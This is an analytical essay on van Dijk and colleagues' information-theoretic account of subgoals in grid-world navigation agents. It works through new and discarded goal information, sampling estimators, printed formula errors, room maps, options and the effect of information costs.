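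The sum of new goal information can't exceed the entropy of the goal, because the agent can't learn more about the goal than there is to know. The sum of relevant goal information has no such limit. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions and needs 1 bit for each, while its goal contains 9.4 bits. At least 10.6 of the 20 bits must then repeat information that the agent used earlier in the run. In the two-lane example, the agent uses 2 bits per run in either version. Both bits are new in version A, but one is a repeat in version B.

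Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study nearly the same total in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They want to measure how much power people keep when AI systems act alongside them. Their "goal revelation" is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It equals the sum of new goal information whenever the person's actions can be determined from the states, as in the two-lane example.

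They also give two reasons why an observer may still be unsure of the goal at the end. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, which they call aliasing, or different behaviours may lead to indistinguishable sequences of states, which they call ambiguity. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, the observer learns at most 1 bit. Only differences between goals that change behaviour can produce new goal information. In version B, the bit y remains unknown because of aliasing, since two goals that differ only in y produce identical runs. No state can therefore be a transition state for y, however important y may be in the description of the goal.

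Van Dijk's quantities show where behaviour depends on the goal but, like goal revelation, they don't show whether this dependence helps the agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. One delivers the intended goal 90% of the time, and the other swaps the goals, so the person never gets the intended one. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both. Similarly, an agent that always took the wrong lane and the wrong exit would have exactly the values in the table. Van Dijk's transition states are connected to success only because he first finds a policy that performs well.

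### Estimating the quantities from sampled runs

In a large grid, one can't list every possible history. With four moves there are about a million sequences of ten actions and about a trillion of twenty. Van Dijk therefore samples runs and keeps track of what an observer would believe about the goal. For new goal information the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a goal, and let the agent act on it according to the policy found earlier.
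2. Start the observer's beliefs with the same probability for every goal.
3. In each state s, calculate the entropy of these beliefs.
4. When the agent takes action a, multiply the probability of each goal g by π(a|s,g) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
5. Calculate the entropy again and credit the drop to state s.
6. Repeat for many runs, and average the drops for each state.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule:

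p(g|e, s, a) = π(a|s,g) p(g|e) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all goals. The probability of the next state doesn't appear, because it is the same for every goal and cancels. Models of how people guess each other's goals use the same update. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a simulated observer gives a weight to each candidate goal and multiplies it by the probability of every action that it sees. Because the environment there is deterministic, this gives the exact probabilities.

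In a run of the two-lane example with x = 0 and y = 1, where 0 is left and 1 is right, the observer starts with probability ¼ for each of the four goals, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The agent takes the left lane, which rules out both goals with x = 1. The other two now have probability ½ each, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the first fork gets a credit of 1 bit. Every goal calls for the same move in the corridor, so the observer's beliefs don't change there. In version A, the agent then takes the right exit, which leaves a single goal, so the second fork also gets a credit of 1 bit. In version B, the agent takes the left exit, as it would for either remaining goal, so the second fork gets no credit.

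The method is practical because the policy is known. The observer's beliefs after any run are exact, and the only approximation comes from averaging over some of the possible runs instead of all of them. A run of 20 steps with 680 possible goals takes about 13,600 multiplications. If runs end when the agent reaches its goal, the update must also rule out every cell the agent passes without stopping, which can be done by treating "stop" as one more action.

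A single drop can be negative. If the observer is 90% sure of one goal and the agent does something that fits the other one nine times better, the beliefs move to 50–50 and the uncertainty rises by about half a bit. Such rises disappear in a long average, but they add noise in states that few runs visit. One can avoid them by working with the uncertainty about the action, which is the other form of the mutual information that van Dijk gives. The observer's beliefs yield a forecast of the next action,

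p(a|e,s) = Σ p(g|e) π(a|s,g)

and the new goal information for that history is the average divergence of the policy from the forecast:

Σ p(g|e) Σ π(a|s,g) log [ π(a|s,g) / p(a|e,s) ]

This estimate is never negative and requires no sampling of the present action. It has the same structure as the one Strouse and colleagues use for ordinary goal information. They draw a goal, run the agent, measure at each step how far the policy departs from the agent's habit in that state, and average over steps and runs. The habit ignores the history, so if an agent acts on the same bit ten times, their estimate counts that bit ten times. Replacing the habit with a forecast that takes the history into account avoids counting the repeats.

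For discarded goal information, van Dijk says only that the estimation is similar. One way is to collect all runs in which the agent takes action a in state s and average the observers' beliefs after that action. This average is the latecomer's belief. Its entropy minus the average entropy of the individual beliefs is the discarded goal information for that action, which is then averaged over actions. At the second fork in version A, each observer who saw the left exit is certain of a goal, which has x = 0 for half of the observers and x = 1 for the other half. The average belief has an entropy of 1 bit and the individual beliefs have an entropy of 0, which gives the 1 bit in the table. This estimate tends to be too low when there are few runs. With a single run, the average belief is the same as the individual belief, so the result is 0 whatever the true value.

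The estimator in van Dijk's thesis contains an error as printed. For the uncertainty about the goal given the history, it reads

H(G|E,s) ≈ −(1/n) Σ Σ log p(g|e,s)

where the outer sum runs over the n sampled runs and the inner one over goals. Entropy requires each logarithm to be weighted by its probability, and that weight is missing. The result can be badly wrong. When an observer's beliefs go from 50–50 to 90–10, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The printed formula gives a rise from 2 to 3.47. Once the observer rules out any goal completely, the formula gives infinity, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. In the two-lane example this happens after the first choice.

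The printed formula can be repaired either by putting the weight back, so that the inner sum becomes Σ p(g|e,s) log p(g|e,s), or by deleting the inner sum and using only the logarithm for the goal drawn in that run. Both versions converge to the correct entropy, and the printed one looks like a mixture of the two. The formula for the entropy after the action has the same error.

The thesis's definition of new goal information also omits a weight. It adds up the contributions of all histories without multiplying each by its probability p(e|s). At the second fork in version A, the two possible histories, one for each lane, are equally likely and contribute 1 bit each. Their weighted average is 1 bit, but the printed formula gives 2 bits, which is more than a choice between two exits can require. These errors are probably in the write-up and not in the calculations. An optimal agent's actions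 rule out goals all the time, so a program that followed the printed estimator would have produced infinite values in much of the grid, and van Dijk could not have drawn maps from them.

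## What the room-navigation experiments found

Van Dijk and colleagues drew the first maps of goal information in 2010, for a grid of six rooms connected by doorways. The agent chooses among four moves and earns its only reward at the goal, which is equally likely to be any free cell in the rooms. They found the policy that achieves the highest expected utility with the least goal information. Then they made two maps, shading each cell in one by the goal information the agent needs there, I(G;A|s), and in the other by how much of that information is new.

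### Where the agent needs the most information

In the first map, the agent needs the most goal information in the middle of the world and less in remote cells and beside walls. In the middle, the goal may lie in any direction, so the agent can need close to the maximum of 2 bits. From a remote cell, most goals lie in the same direction, so the agent has a default move and needs goal information only for the exceptions. If nine goals in ten require the default move and the rest require one other move, it needs 0.47 bits. Walls leave fewer useful moves and so reduce the information needed further. For the same reason, the agent often needs less in a doorway than in the cells next to it.

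Van Dijk's thesis has a similar map but explains it differently. He argues that an agent in an outer cell rarely turns back towards the centre, because it is usually on its way to a goal in the outer region. The 2010 explanation is that the usual move from an outer cell is towards the centre, because most goals are there. They differ because the 2010 explanation considers every possible goal in each cell, while the thesis considers only the goals of agents that actually reach that cell. The 2010 explanation fits the calculation better, since the standard minimisation gives every goal its original probability in every state.

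The first map also has local peaks in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away. The peaks are clearest at crossing points, which are cells in open space where the routes to different doorways split. Van Dijk and colleagues observed that the agent's routes tend to run from one peak to another.

### Where the information is new

The second map shows new goal information averaged over sequences of up to five steps. Some of the peaks in the first map appear here too. This is expected, because if the agent needs more goal information in a cell than in its neighbours, it can't have been using all of that information one step earlier. But in some cells the agent needs a lot of goal information, little of which is new, as two pairs of cells in the map illustrate.

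The agent needs almost the same amount of information about its goal at cells a and b, which have the darkest shading in the first map. Much more of that information is new at b, which is in front of a doorway. The agent also needs about the same amount at c and d, but at c it has already been using more of that information. The past must therefore predict the agent's move better at a than at b, and better at c than at d.

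Overall, the largest transitions were at doorways and corners. Van Dijk and colleagues explain the doorways as they do the example of the robot and the floor tile. At a doorway, the agent stops considering which room its goal is in and starts considering where in the room the goal is.

The paper doesn't explain the result for corners, which is puzzling because an agent in the corner of a room has only two useful moves and so needs at most 1 bit of goal information. The short sequences may be responsible. At the first step of a sequence the agent has no history, so all the goal information it uses counts as new. An agent on a shortest route has little reason to enter a corner unless its goal is there, so most agents that make a decision in a corner have probably just started there. If the average includes first steps, that alone would make corners look like transitions. Including them would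 also make the second map more like the first everywhere, so the contrast between a and b may be larger than it looks from the shading.

### The maps in the thesis

Van Dijk repeated the analysis in his thesis, using a reward of −1 per step and a history that includes past states, and added a second map for discarded goal information. The new reward should make no difference to an optimal agent, because the best policies under both reward schemes are exactly those that take shortest routes.

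The thesis's results come from more than one world. The main example is a larger grid that Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto had used in their research on subgoals. The 9.4 bits that specify a goal and the average of 1.06 bits per decision both come from that grid. The maps of new and discarded information come from a six-room world, as do the trade-off between goal and state information and some experiments that group goals into clusters. Comparing those maps with the 1.06 bits therefore can't show what share of the agent's goal information is new. The caption of the thesis's map of relevant goal information doesn't name its world.

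Van Dijk also multiplied each cell's value by the probability of finding the agent there. These products add up to the average flow of information per decision, so the shading shows each cell's contribution to the total flow into or out of working memory. This is useful for studying memory load but less so for finding subgoals, since a cell can be dark just because the agent is often there. A cell where the agent needs 0.2 new bits and spends 5% of its time gets the same shade as one where it needs 1 bit and spends 1%. The weighting may also be why corners no longer stand out. Van Dijk doesn't mention them in his discussion of the new maps.

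The formula for these probabilities in his appendix doesn't match the rest of the model, because it averages the policy over all goals at every step, as if the agent drew a new goal before each move. In a corridor of eleven cells with all goals equally likely, an agent that starts in a random cell and keeps its goal until it arrives makes 14% of its decisions in the middle cell and 2% in each end cell. An agent that draws a new goal before every move makes 25% of its decisions in the middle and only 0.1% at each end, because whenever it leaves the middle, most of its possible new goals lie back in that direction. The thesis maps therefore probably give central cells too much weight. The map of preferred paths, which shows a lattice of cells in line with the doorways, uses the same formula.

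### Two kinds of transition

Most importantly, these maps show two kinds of transition state. Around doorways, both new and discarded goal information are high. At crossing points, new goal information has local peaks, but discarded information does not. An agent thus replaces part of its working memory at a doorway, but mostly adds to it at a crossing point. Van Dijk notes that most earlier research would recognise only the doorways as subgoals, and that his two quantities can distinguish the two kinds without any description of the building.

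Both maps use the same visit weights, so the weights can't explain why a crossing point is a peak in one map and not in the other. The difference must come from the information itself. Some of the crossing points also stood out in the 2010 map, which used a different definition of history, and this supports the peaks in new information.

In the thesis, van Dijk again explains the high values around doorways by the agent's switch from finding the next room to finding the goal within it. To test this explanation on a smaller world, suppose two rooms of seven by seven cells share a single doorway in the middle of the wall between them, and an agent is crossing from the west room to a goal in the east room. In the doorway it always continues east. Its past already predicts this move, so the new goal information is 0. In the first cell of the east room, the agent has to set off towards one of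 the 48 other cells, which requires at least 0.57 bits of goal information under any optimal policy. All of this information is new, because the agent's walk to the doorway would have been the same for every goal in the east room. The agent therefore needs the new information one step after the doorway. This agrees with van Dijk's statement that the values are high "around" the doorways, and with the position of cell b in the 2010 map.

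The discarded information is harder to account for. According to van Dijk, the agent discards the fact that its goal is in the next room. But an observer who sees the agent in the doorway, heading east, can tell that the goal is in the next room without knowing the agent's earlier steps, so the discarded goal information in this doorway is 0.

The value is higher if the agent's route to the doorway narrows down its goal further. This can happen when there are two possible routes and agents from one of the rooms use this doorway for only some of the goals beyond it. The six-room world may have such loops, and the visit weights also darken doorways that the agent uses often. But van Dijk's explanation doesn't fully account for the dark cells in his map, and the shading doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes. His evidence that agents load information near doorways and at crossing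 points is therefore stronger than his evidence about where they unload it.

### Why the agent waits until the crossing point

Van Dijk and colleagues give two explanations of the crossing points. In the least-commitment explanation, the agent puts off choosing between two rooms until it reaches the crossing point, where it has to choose.

Suppose a single room is seven cells wide and seven cells deep, with one doorway in the middle of the north wall and another in the middle of the east wall. The agent starts in the south-west corner, and its goal is equally likely to be beyond either doorway. A shortest route to the north doorway never goes east of the middle column, and a shortest route to the east doorway never goes north of the middle row. Until the agent reaches the centre, at least one move always suits both goals. The policy that minimises goal information always takes such a move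 and uses 0 bits. At the centre, the agent must go north for one goal and east for the other, so it needs 1 bit. This crossing point is four steps from either doorway, so a peak in goal information can lie well away from the doorways that cause it.

At the crossing point, the agent has behaved the same way for both goals, so its past contains no information about which goal it has. All of this bit is therefore new, and the agent has no earlier information about the goal to discard. Van Dijk found this pattern in his maps.

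An agent that flips a coin whenever two moves are equally good earns the same reward but doesn't wait. In about a third of runs it misses the centre, because it goes too far north or east to reach the other doorway by a shortest route. It still reveals 1 bit about its goal by the time it reaches a doorway, but does so over several cells. The sharp peak at the crossing point therefore depends on the policy as well as the shape of the room.

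Waiting to commit to a doorway would help if the goal could change. The agent that minimises goal information reaches the centre after six steps, with both doorways still four steps away. If its goal then switched to the other doorway, its total route would still be ten steps, the shortest possible. A coin-flipping agent bound for the north doorway might have spent its first six steps walking up the west wall. If its goal then switched to the east doorway, it would need ten more steps, for a total of sixteen.

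Van Dijk and colleagues relate this to empowerment, a measure of how much observable control an agent can have over its environment. An agent that minimises goal information keeps its options open on the way to a goal, while one that seeks empowerment does so without having a task.

Whether the agent can put off the choice depends on where it comes from. If it starts near the north-east corner of the same room, one cell in from each wall, it must go north or west to reach the north doorway and south or east to reach the east doorway. No move suits both goals, so the agent has to choose at its first step. A crossing point is a decision point only for agents that arrive from certain directions, and its value in a map is an average over all directions of arrival.

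The other explanation, the goal-concealing reading, describes the same choice from an observer's position. While the agent walks to the centre of the room, an observer who knows its policy learns nothing about which doorway it will use. The observer learns this from the agent's next move and can then rule out every goal beyond the other doorway. The observer gains the same 1 bit that the agent had to use, so the peaks in the map are also where the agent reveals the most about its goal.

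In his thesis, van Dijk remarks that an agent of this kind can look antisocial because it reveals as little as it can about its intentions. He suggests studying groups of agents, where concealment would help against an adversary but might make cooperation harder. Strouse and colleagues later tested both situations in their experiment with Alice and Bob. Neither reading is a separate prediction that could further support the maps, because both describe the same minimised quantity.

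### Limits of the evidence

Both publications present their results as shaded maps without values for individual cells. The map of new information shows that b is darker than a, but not whether the difference is 0.1 bits or a whole bit. Neither publication sets a threshold for how dark a cell must be to count as a transition state. A threshold matters in practice because *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* must identify these states to build a hierarchical policy from them.

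Van Dijk reports no statistical test. This matters less than it would in an experiment with people or animals, since anyone who has the layout of the grid can recalculate the policy. But he estimated new and discarded information from sampled runs, and his description of the method doesn't say how many. Estimates for cells that few runs visit could be noisy, and a weak local peak could be due to chance. Error bars would show whether it was, and they would be easy to add because one can simulate as many runs as necessary.

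The worlds are also small, and moves are deterministic. Van Dijk tried his goal clustering on layouts with four, six and nine rooms and on an asymmetric one, but he shows transition maps only for the six-room layout. A test with moves that sometimes fail would be useful, because an agent that lands in the wrong cell may need information about its goal in places where it otherwise wouldn't.

The grid may matter even more, because crossing points depend on ties between routes. In the seven-by-seven room, every route that goes only north and east to a doorway has the same length. An agent that could walk in any direction would have just one shortest route to each doorway, a straight line, and the two lines would part at the first step. Van Dijk acknowledges that in continuous space his preferred paths would disappear for an agent that must be perfectly optimal. He replies that real agents rarely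 need to be perfect, and that a little tolerance restores the choice between routes. In this room, the tolerance would have to be about 8%, because walking to a doorway through the centre is that much longer than walking straight there. Doorways don't depend on ties, because the agent has to pass through them however it moves.

Neither publication shows results from another subgoal method on the same maps, although van Dijk and colleagues had complained about the lack of such comparisons. Van Dijk says that the states he finds at doorways tend to coincide with the usual subgoals, and he took his larger grid from researchers who had already used it to test their own method. A comparison on that grid would be most informative at the crossing points, because a method that detects only bottlenecks is unlikely to select a cell in the middle of an open room.

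## Whether these states deserve to be called subgoals

The maps show where an agent needs new information about its goal, but it is a further step to call those places subgoals. Van Dijk and colleagues take this step by definition, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Agents use as little information about their goal as they can without performing worse.
2. For such an agent, the information it needs changes sharply at a few states.
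3. When an agent has to know something new about its goal, its task has changed.
4. These states therefore end one subtask and begin another, as subgoals do.

### What the agent has to economise on

The argument depends on assuming a particular version of the parsimony hypothesis. In the room with a north and an east doorway, one agent waits until the centre to choose between them and another flips a coin whenever two moves are equally good. Both have loaded 1 bit about their goal by the time they reach a doorway, so neither would have an advantage if only loading were penalized. The waiting agent does better only if agents are also penalized for using goal information at each decision, or for holding it in working memory between decisions. From the far corner, an agent that chooses its doorway at the start has to hold that bit for ten steps, and one that chooses at the centre holds it for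 four.

If the channel between persistent and working memory were so narrow that the agent could load only half a bit per step, the agent would have to start fetching the doorway bit before it reached the centre. It could still walk the same route, so the peak in the map would stay where it is, but the peak would no longer show where the information enters working memory.

The case for calling the states just beyond doorways subgoals depends much less on the hypothesis that agents save information about their goals. In the two-room example, an agent that has just come through the door needs at least 0.57 bits of new information under any optimal policy, whether or not it tries to save information. Doubts about the hypothesis are therefore a reason to doubt the crossing points, but not these states.

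### Whether only a few states stand out

An agent also needs new information in places that people wouldn't normally call subgoals. Suppose there are six rooms of seven by seven cells, and the goal is equally likely to be any of the 294 cells. Specifying the goal takes 8.2 bits, 2.6 for the room and 5.6 for the cell within it. If the agent's route to a room is the same for every goal inside, it still needs all 5.6 bits when it enters. It therefore needs more than two thirds of the information about the goal after it has passed every doorway and crossing point.

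How much of this appears in a map depends on whether stopping counts as a decision. Suppose an agent enters a dead-end corridor of seven cells, and its goal is equally likely to be any of them. Van Dijk gives his agent four moves but no "stop", and the run ends when it reaches the goal. The agent walks straight ahead whatever its goal, so it needs no goal information anywhere in the corridor. But if the agent must decide in each cell whether to stop, it needs 0.59 bits in the first cell, and the amount rises to 1 bit in the sixth, where the goal is either that cell or the last one. The agent needs the same amount of new information at the crossing point between the two doorways.

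Both models describe the same walk, and it's not obvious which is right. A person looking for an office along a corridor does have to know when to stop. So the claim that the information changes sharply at only a few states depends partly on how one lists the actions. The claim is plausible for navigation with four moves, but would need checking again for any other task.

### Whether new information means a new task

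A task can have an obvious subgoal that requires no goal information. Suppose all of an agent's possible goals lie behind one locked door, and the key hangs on a hook at the other end of the building. Whatever its goal, the agent walks to the hook, takes the key and walks to the door. It uses no goal information until it is inside, so both new and discarded goal information are 0 at the hook. *Learning Representations in Model-Free* (2018) describes subgoals as "states that are generally useful to attain", and getting the key fits this description because it is useful for every goal in the set.

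The definition can also produce too many subgoals. Sutton and colleagues mention a traveller who calls a taxi, which involves finding a telephone and dialling each digit. If the traveller might have to call any number, with all digits equally likely, each key press requires 3.3 bits of new information. Every press is then a transition, although most people would say that the traveller is doing one thing, dialling a number. It is fair to reply that each digit is a very small subtask, since behaviour has subtasks on many scales, but then the definition gives only the finest division and does not determine which pieces belong together.

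So needing new goal information isn't the same as having reached a subgoal in the ordinary sense. In his thesis, Van Dijk more modestly offers the results as an "intrinsically grounded justification" for defining subgoals. This is better understood as a proposal for dividing up a family of tasks, and it should be judged by what the division is useful for.

### From transition states to options

Van Dijk and Polani presented *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* in April 2011 at an IEEE symposium on adaptive dynamic programming and reinforcement learning. In it, they treat transition states as subgoals for one class of tasks, a set of goals on a fixed transition graph, which maps the states that each action can lead to. They then build options from these states automatically, aiming to speed up learning and let an agent carry skills over to other tasks.

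In general, one can build an option around a chosen end state as follows:

1. Choose the cells where the agent may start the option, such as all the cells of the room it has to leave.
2. Give the agent a temporary reward of −1 per step until it reaches the end state, and find the best policy for this small task.
3. Make the agent stop with probability 1 at the end state and anywhere outside the starting cells, and with probability 0 elsewhere.
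4. Add the option to the list of things the agent can choose to do.

Sutton and colleagues describe docking with a battery charger as an option for a robot. The robot may start this option wherever it can see the charger, and it stops when it has docked or can no longer see the charger. Single moves are also options, each lasting one step. The agent uses a higher-level policy to choose among the options, and it can choose again each time one ends.

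It makes sense to end options where the agent needs new information about its goal, because the goal affects the agent's behavior only when it chooses an option. While an option runs, the agent follows a policy that depends on the state and perhaps on what has happened since the option began, but not on the goal. If the agent reaches a state where the right action depends on something new about the goal, either the option has to end there or the agent must have had more options to choose from at the start.

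In version A of the two-lane example, where the lane depends on x and the exit on y, the agent can have one option for each lane and one for each exit, four in total. It makes two choices of 1 bit each. If its options didn't end at the second fork, it would also need four, one for each combination of lane and exit. But with ten independent forks in a row, an agent whose options end at every fork needs 20, while an agent whose options run from start to finish needs 1,024.

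In version B, where the exit depends on x again, two options are enough: left lane and left exit, or right lane and right exit. The agent makes one 1-bit choice. An option that ended at the second fork would only make the agent consult its goal again for information it had already used. The measure gives the right answer here, since the second fork is a transition state in version A but not in version B.

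This measure doesn't always identify every place where an option has to end. If version A has a third fork where the turn depends on x again, the new goal information there is 0. But an option that began at the second fork can't use the lane, since Sutton and colleagues allow an option's policy to depend only on events after the option started. The agent has to end its option at the third fork and consult its goal, or choose among more options at the second. A measure that restarted the history with each option would mark the third fork correctly, but calculating it would require knowing the options first.

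This is still the best support for the claim that new information means a new subtask. It also explains the case of the key. An agent whose goals all lie behind the locked door can fetch the key and unlock the door within a single option, because it has nothing to choose on the way. The hook where the key hangs is a subgoal if subgoals are states the agent must reach before the door will open, but not if they are states where the agent has to consult its goal again.

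### A place to decide or a state to achieve

People try to reach a subgoal, such as a doorway, because it gets them closer to what they want. A crossing point therefore doesn't seem to be a subgoal, since nobody goes to the middle of a room in order to make up their mind there.

In Van Dijk's description of hierarchical behaviour, the agent chooses a new option only at certain states, and these are subgoals because each marks the end of the subtask that an option performs. On this view, a state can be both something to achieve and a place to decide without conflict, because every end of an option is both. For example, a walker who reaches a doorway has completed one subtask and must decide what to do next.

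This answers the objection to the word, but an option that leads to a crossing point may still be of little use. In the seven-by-seven room with a north and an east doorway, the centre lies on a shortest route to both doorways from only 16 of the 49 cells (counting the centre itself). An agent that starts one cell in from the north-east corner can reach either doorway in four steps, but would need eight if it went to the centre first. Letting the agent start the option only in those 16 cells avoids this detour. An option that leads to a doorway needs no such restriction, because an agent anywhere in the room has to reach a doorway if its goal is outside.

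Even within the 16 cells, the agent gains little. Without an option for the centre, it needs two options, one for each doorway, and makes one choice of 1 bit at the start. Adding the centre option means it needs three options and makes the same choice later. The delay would help if the goal might change on the way, or if the agent didn't yet know its goal when it set out, but the model excludes both because the agent receives its goal at the start and keeps it. The only remaining benefit is the saving in working memory, which matters only if the parsimony hypothesis is true of the agent.

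Crossing points are therefore real decision points for an economical agent, and an option can reasonably end at one if the agent would pass through it anyway. There is much less reason to send the agent to a crossing point than to a doorway.

### Where to draw the line

An agent that uses options either stops at a state or continues, but it can need more or less new information about its goal. Van Dijk and colleagues require a "significant" change, and van Dijk's thesis refers to "salient" transition points. Neither term specifies a threshold, and the theory doesn't provide one.

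One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to look for local peaks, states where the agent needs more new information than in any neighbouring state. Van Dijk picks out the crossing points on his map this way. But a peak can be arbitrarily small, since a state with 0.02 bits is a peak if its neighbours have 0.01. Another way is to make the stopping probability rise with the amount of new information, as the options framework allows any probability from 0 to 1. This requires choosing a formula to turn bits into probabilities, which is the same problem in another form.

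A cut-off in bits alone is probably the wrong criterion, because bits don't measure how much reward a mistake loses. In the variant of version A where the correct exit matches the correct lane three times out of four, the agent would be wrong one time in four if its option continued and always took the matching exit. Doing without the new information in this way is sensible when the reward for the exit is tiny and a bad mistake when it is large, but that information is 0.81 bits in both cases. The weight β could relate bits to reward. An agent with a finite β already uses less information where mistakes lose little reward, so one could calculate new goal information for that agent instead of for one that never errs. This would weaken the unimportant transitions, though it still wouldn't settle how strong a transition has to be.

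A method that Van Dijk developed for a different purpose counts regions without a threshold. It compresses the goal into a small number of labels that keep as much as possible of the information relevant to action. Goals in the same room tend to get the same label, and the borders between labels tend to lie at doorways. The method then divides the information that the labels carry about the goal by the most that this number of labels could carry. In layouts with four, six and nine rooms, this ratio is highest when there are as many labels as rooms.

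The ratio measures how evenly the labels divide the goals, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the number of subtasks is right. Each goal gets exactly one label, so the ratio reaches 1 whenever all labels cover equally many goals. Labels that match the rooms score high because the rooms are about equal in size. In an asymmetric layout with six rooms, van Dijk found that seven labels scored highest, because the extra label split one large room and made the regions more even. The differences are also small enough that he plots the ratio on a scale from 0.97 to 1. Because the method groups goals, it gives no information about crossing points. Van Dijk leaves open how many subgoals are best.

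### Subgoals for a particular set of goals

The same building can have different subgoals for different agents. If every goal lies beyond the north doorway, an agent in the room with two doorways needs no goal information at the centre, and the crossing point disappears. If only most of the goals lie beyond it, the crossing point remains but is weaker.

By this definition, an agent with only one possible goal has no subgoals, because it never needs new information about its goal, however long and complicated its task is. Someone who makes the same pot of tea every morning still has to fill the kettle before boiling it, but filling the kettle is not a subgoal.

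Defenders can accept this. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* proposes subgoals only for the current class of tasks, and an agent that always does the same thing can learn one policy without reusable parts. For an agent with many tasks, it seems right that a useful division into subgoals should depend on what those tasks are. An option for reaching a doorway, for example, is not worth learning if no task involves going through it.

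The reply does weaken van Dijk and colleagues' claim that they need only the parsimony hypothesis and none of the assumptions behind the engineers' methods. Someone also has to specify the set of goals and how likely each one is. They treated every cell as equally likely to be the goal, which is a natural choice, but the subgoals follow from it. They have replaced an assumption about which places matter with one about which goals the agent may have. That is an improvement when a researcher can observe the agent's goals, as with a delivery robot that records its errands. It helps less with an animal, whose goals the researcher has to guess.

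### Finding subgoals after solving the task

The most practical objection is that the method seems able to find subgoals only after the agent has learned to reach every goal. Calculating new goal information requires the policy for every goal. In a grid with 680 cells that can each be the goal, this takes about 1.85 million utilities, one for each combination of cell, goal and move. An agent that has learned them all can already act optimally for every goal, so subgoals can't speed up that learning.

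Other methods have requirements too. *Learning Representations in Model-Free* notes that most of the subgoal methods it discusses need a transition graph, and so a model of the environment. But a graph of the same grid has only 2,720 entries, one for each pair of cell and move. If a researcher already has the graph, a computer can quickly find the shortest routes to every goal, so the need for a graph is a weak objection to these methods. The objection matters for an agent that must learn by trial and error, which is the kind of agent subgoals are meant to help.

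One reply is that the agent can learn some of its goals without subgoals, then use the subgoals it finds to learn the rest. In a building with six rooms, it might learn ten goals in each room. These 60 goals should be enough to show where the routes to different rooms separate and where an agent has to start looking for the exact cell. The agent could then build options and use them to learn the other 620 goals. As van Dijk explains, an agent that reuses an option only has to learn when to start it, rather than a separate action for each state it passes through.

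This is plausible, but its success would depend on whether the agent saves more time on the later goals than it spent on the first 60. The options are also specific to one map, so they wouldn't save time in a new building. Van Dijk and colleagues report no learning experiment in their 2010 paper, although they note that researchers usually defend other methods by showing that agents learn faster with them.

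Van Dijk questions whether learning speed is a good test, because an agent can't know in advance which subgoals will help with future tasks it hasn't learned about yet. He has a point, but it also applies to his own method, which needs the set of possible goals to calculate new goal information. An agent that doesn't know its future tasks doesn't have that set.

The other reply is that the theory is meant to explain behaviour, not to speed up learning. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Hierarchical Behaviours* (2009), had already studied how a hierarchy changes the amount of information that an optimal agent must process. In his thesis, van Dijk found that an agent that splits its decisions between layers can reduce the load on each layer, but this increases the load elsewhere. The agent can avoid that increase if it also remembers its earlier actions. A hierarchy can therefore be useful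 even to an agent that has nothing left to learn.

Van Dijk points out that the subgoals in his experiments didn't make the agent perform any better. He intended this, because he wanted to see whether structure would appear where the task didn't require it. He suggests that in evolution, too, the pressure to save information may have first divided behaviour into parts, which later turned out to be useful for new tasks.

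If the aim is explanation, needing the solved policy is no longer a problem, because the researcher calculates it for an animal that has already learned its way around. The two aims call for different evidence, however. The work on layers shows that a hierarchy can save information, but it doesn't show that transition states are the best places to divide it. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* also gives faster learning as a reason for wanting subgoals, and they serve that purpose only if the reply about new goals on the same map is right.

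## How stable the subgoals are when the costs change

If transition states are to serve as subgoals, they shouldn't depend too much on the exact penalty the model places on information. Two weights set this penalty. A high β makes it small relative to the weight on performance, and α sets the relative penalties on information about the state and information about the goal.

In 2010, van Dijk and colleagues varied both weights but plotted only averages over the whole world. Their map of the goal information needed in each cell is for the policy with the highest expected utility. In his thesis, van Dijk also reports only averages when he varies α and the required performance. He doesn't give the β he used for his maps of new and discarded information, although they follow an analysis of an agent that performs as well as possible. The abstract of *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*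 defines relevant goal information as what the agent needs to select "the appropriate action", and mentions no other setting.

These results don't show whether transition states stay in place when the cost of information rises, but one can calculate this for small tasks. Unless a source is named, the figures below are new calculations from van Dijk's policy formula, not his published results.

### An agent that makes mistakes

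In the two-lane example, let D be the reward the agent loses by choosing the wrong lane or the wrong exit. As at the balanced fork considered earlier, the agent chooses correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD))

and needs 1 − h(p) bits of goal information, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1−p. Only the product βD matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β.

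In version A, where the exit depends on y, all the goal information the agent needs at the second fork is new. In version B, where both choices depend on x, an agent that never makes mistakes needs no new goal information there. If the agent does make mistakes, its two choices match only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q = p² + (1−p)². The new goal information at the second fork is then h(q) − h(p), the uncertainty about the exit given the lane minus the uncertainty that remains when the goal is known.

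For βD = 1, p is 0.731 and q is 0.607, so the new information is 0.967 − 0.840 = 0.127 bits. The agent needs 0.160 bits at this fork, so most of that information looks new, even though it depends on the same bit x the agent used to choose its lane.

| βD | Correct choices | Needed at second fork (bits) | New in version A (bits) | New in version B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.127 |
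| 2 | 88% | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.162 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A high information cost thus creates an apparent transition in version B. It is largest when βD is about 2, and disappears only as the agent approaches perfect play. At the fork, the agent discards as much information as it takes in, so it seems to be replacing part of its working memory, as van Dijk found around doorways. Versions A and B are still easy to tell apart when βD is 3 (0.725 against 0.162 bits), but hard to tell apart when it is 1.

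This happens because the lane is no longer a reliable record of x. Whether the agent loads new information depends on why it makes mistakes. If it reads its goal imprecisely and takes a fresh reading at each fork, the second reading adds information about x. If it knows x exactly but sometimes turns the wrong way by accident, it has nothing new to load. The calculation gives 0.127 bits in both cases.

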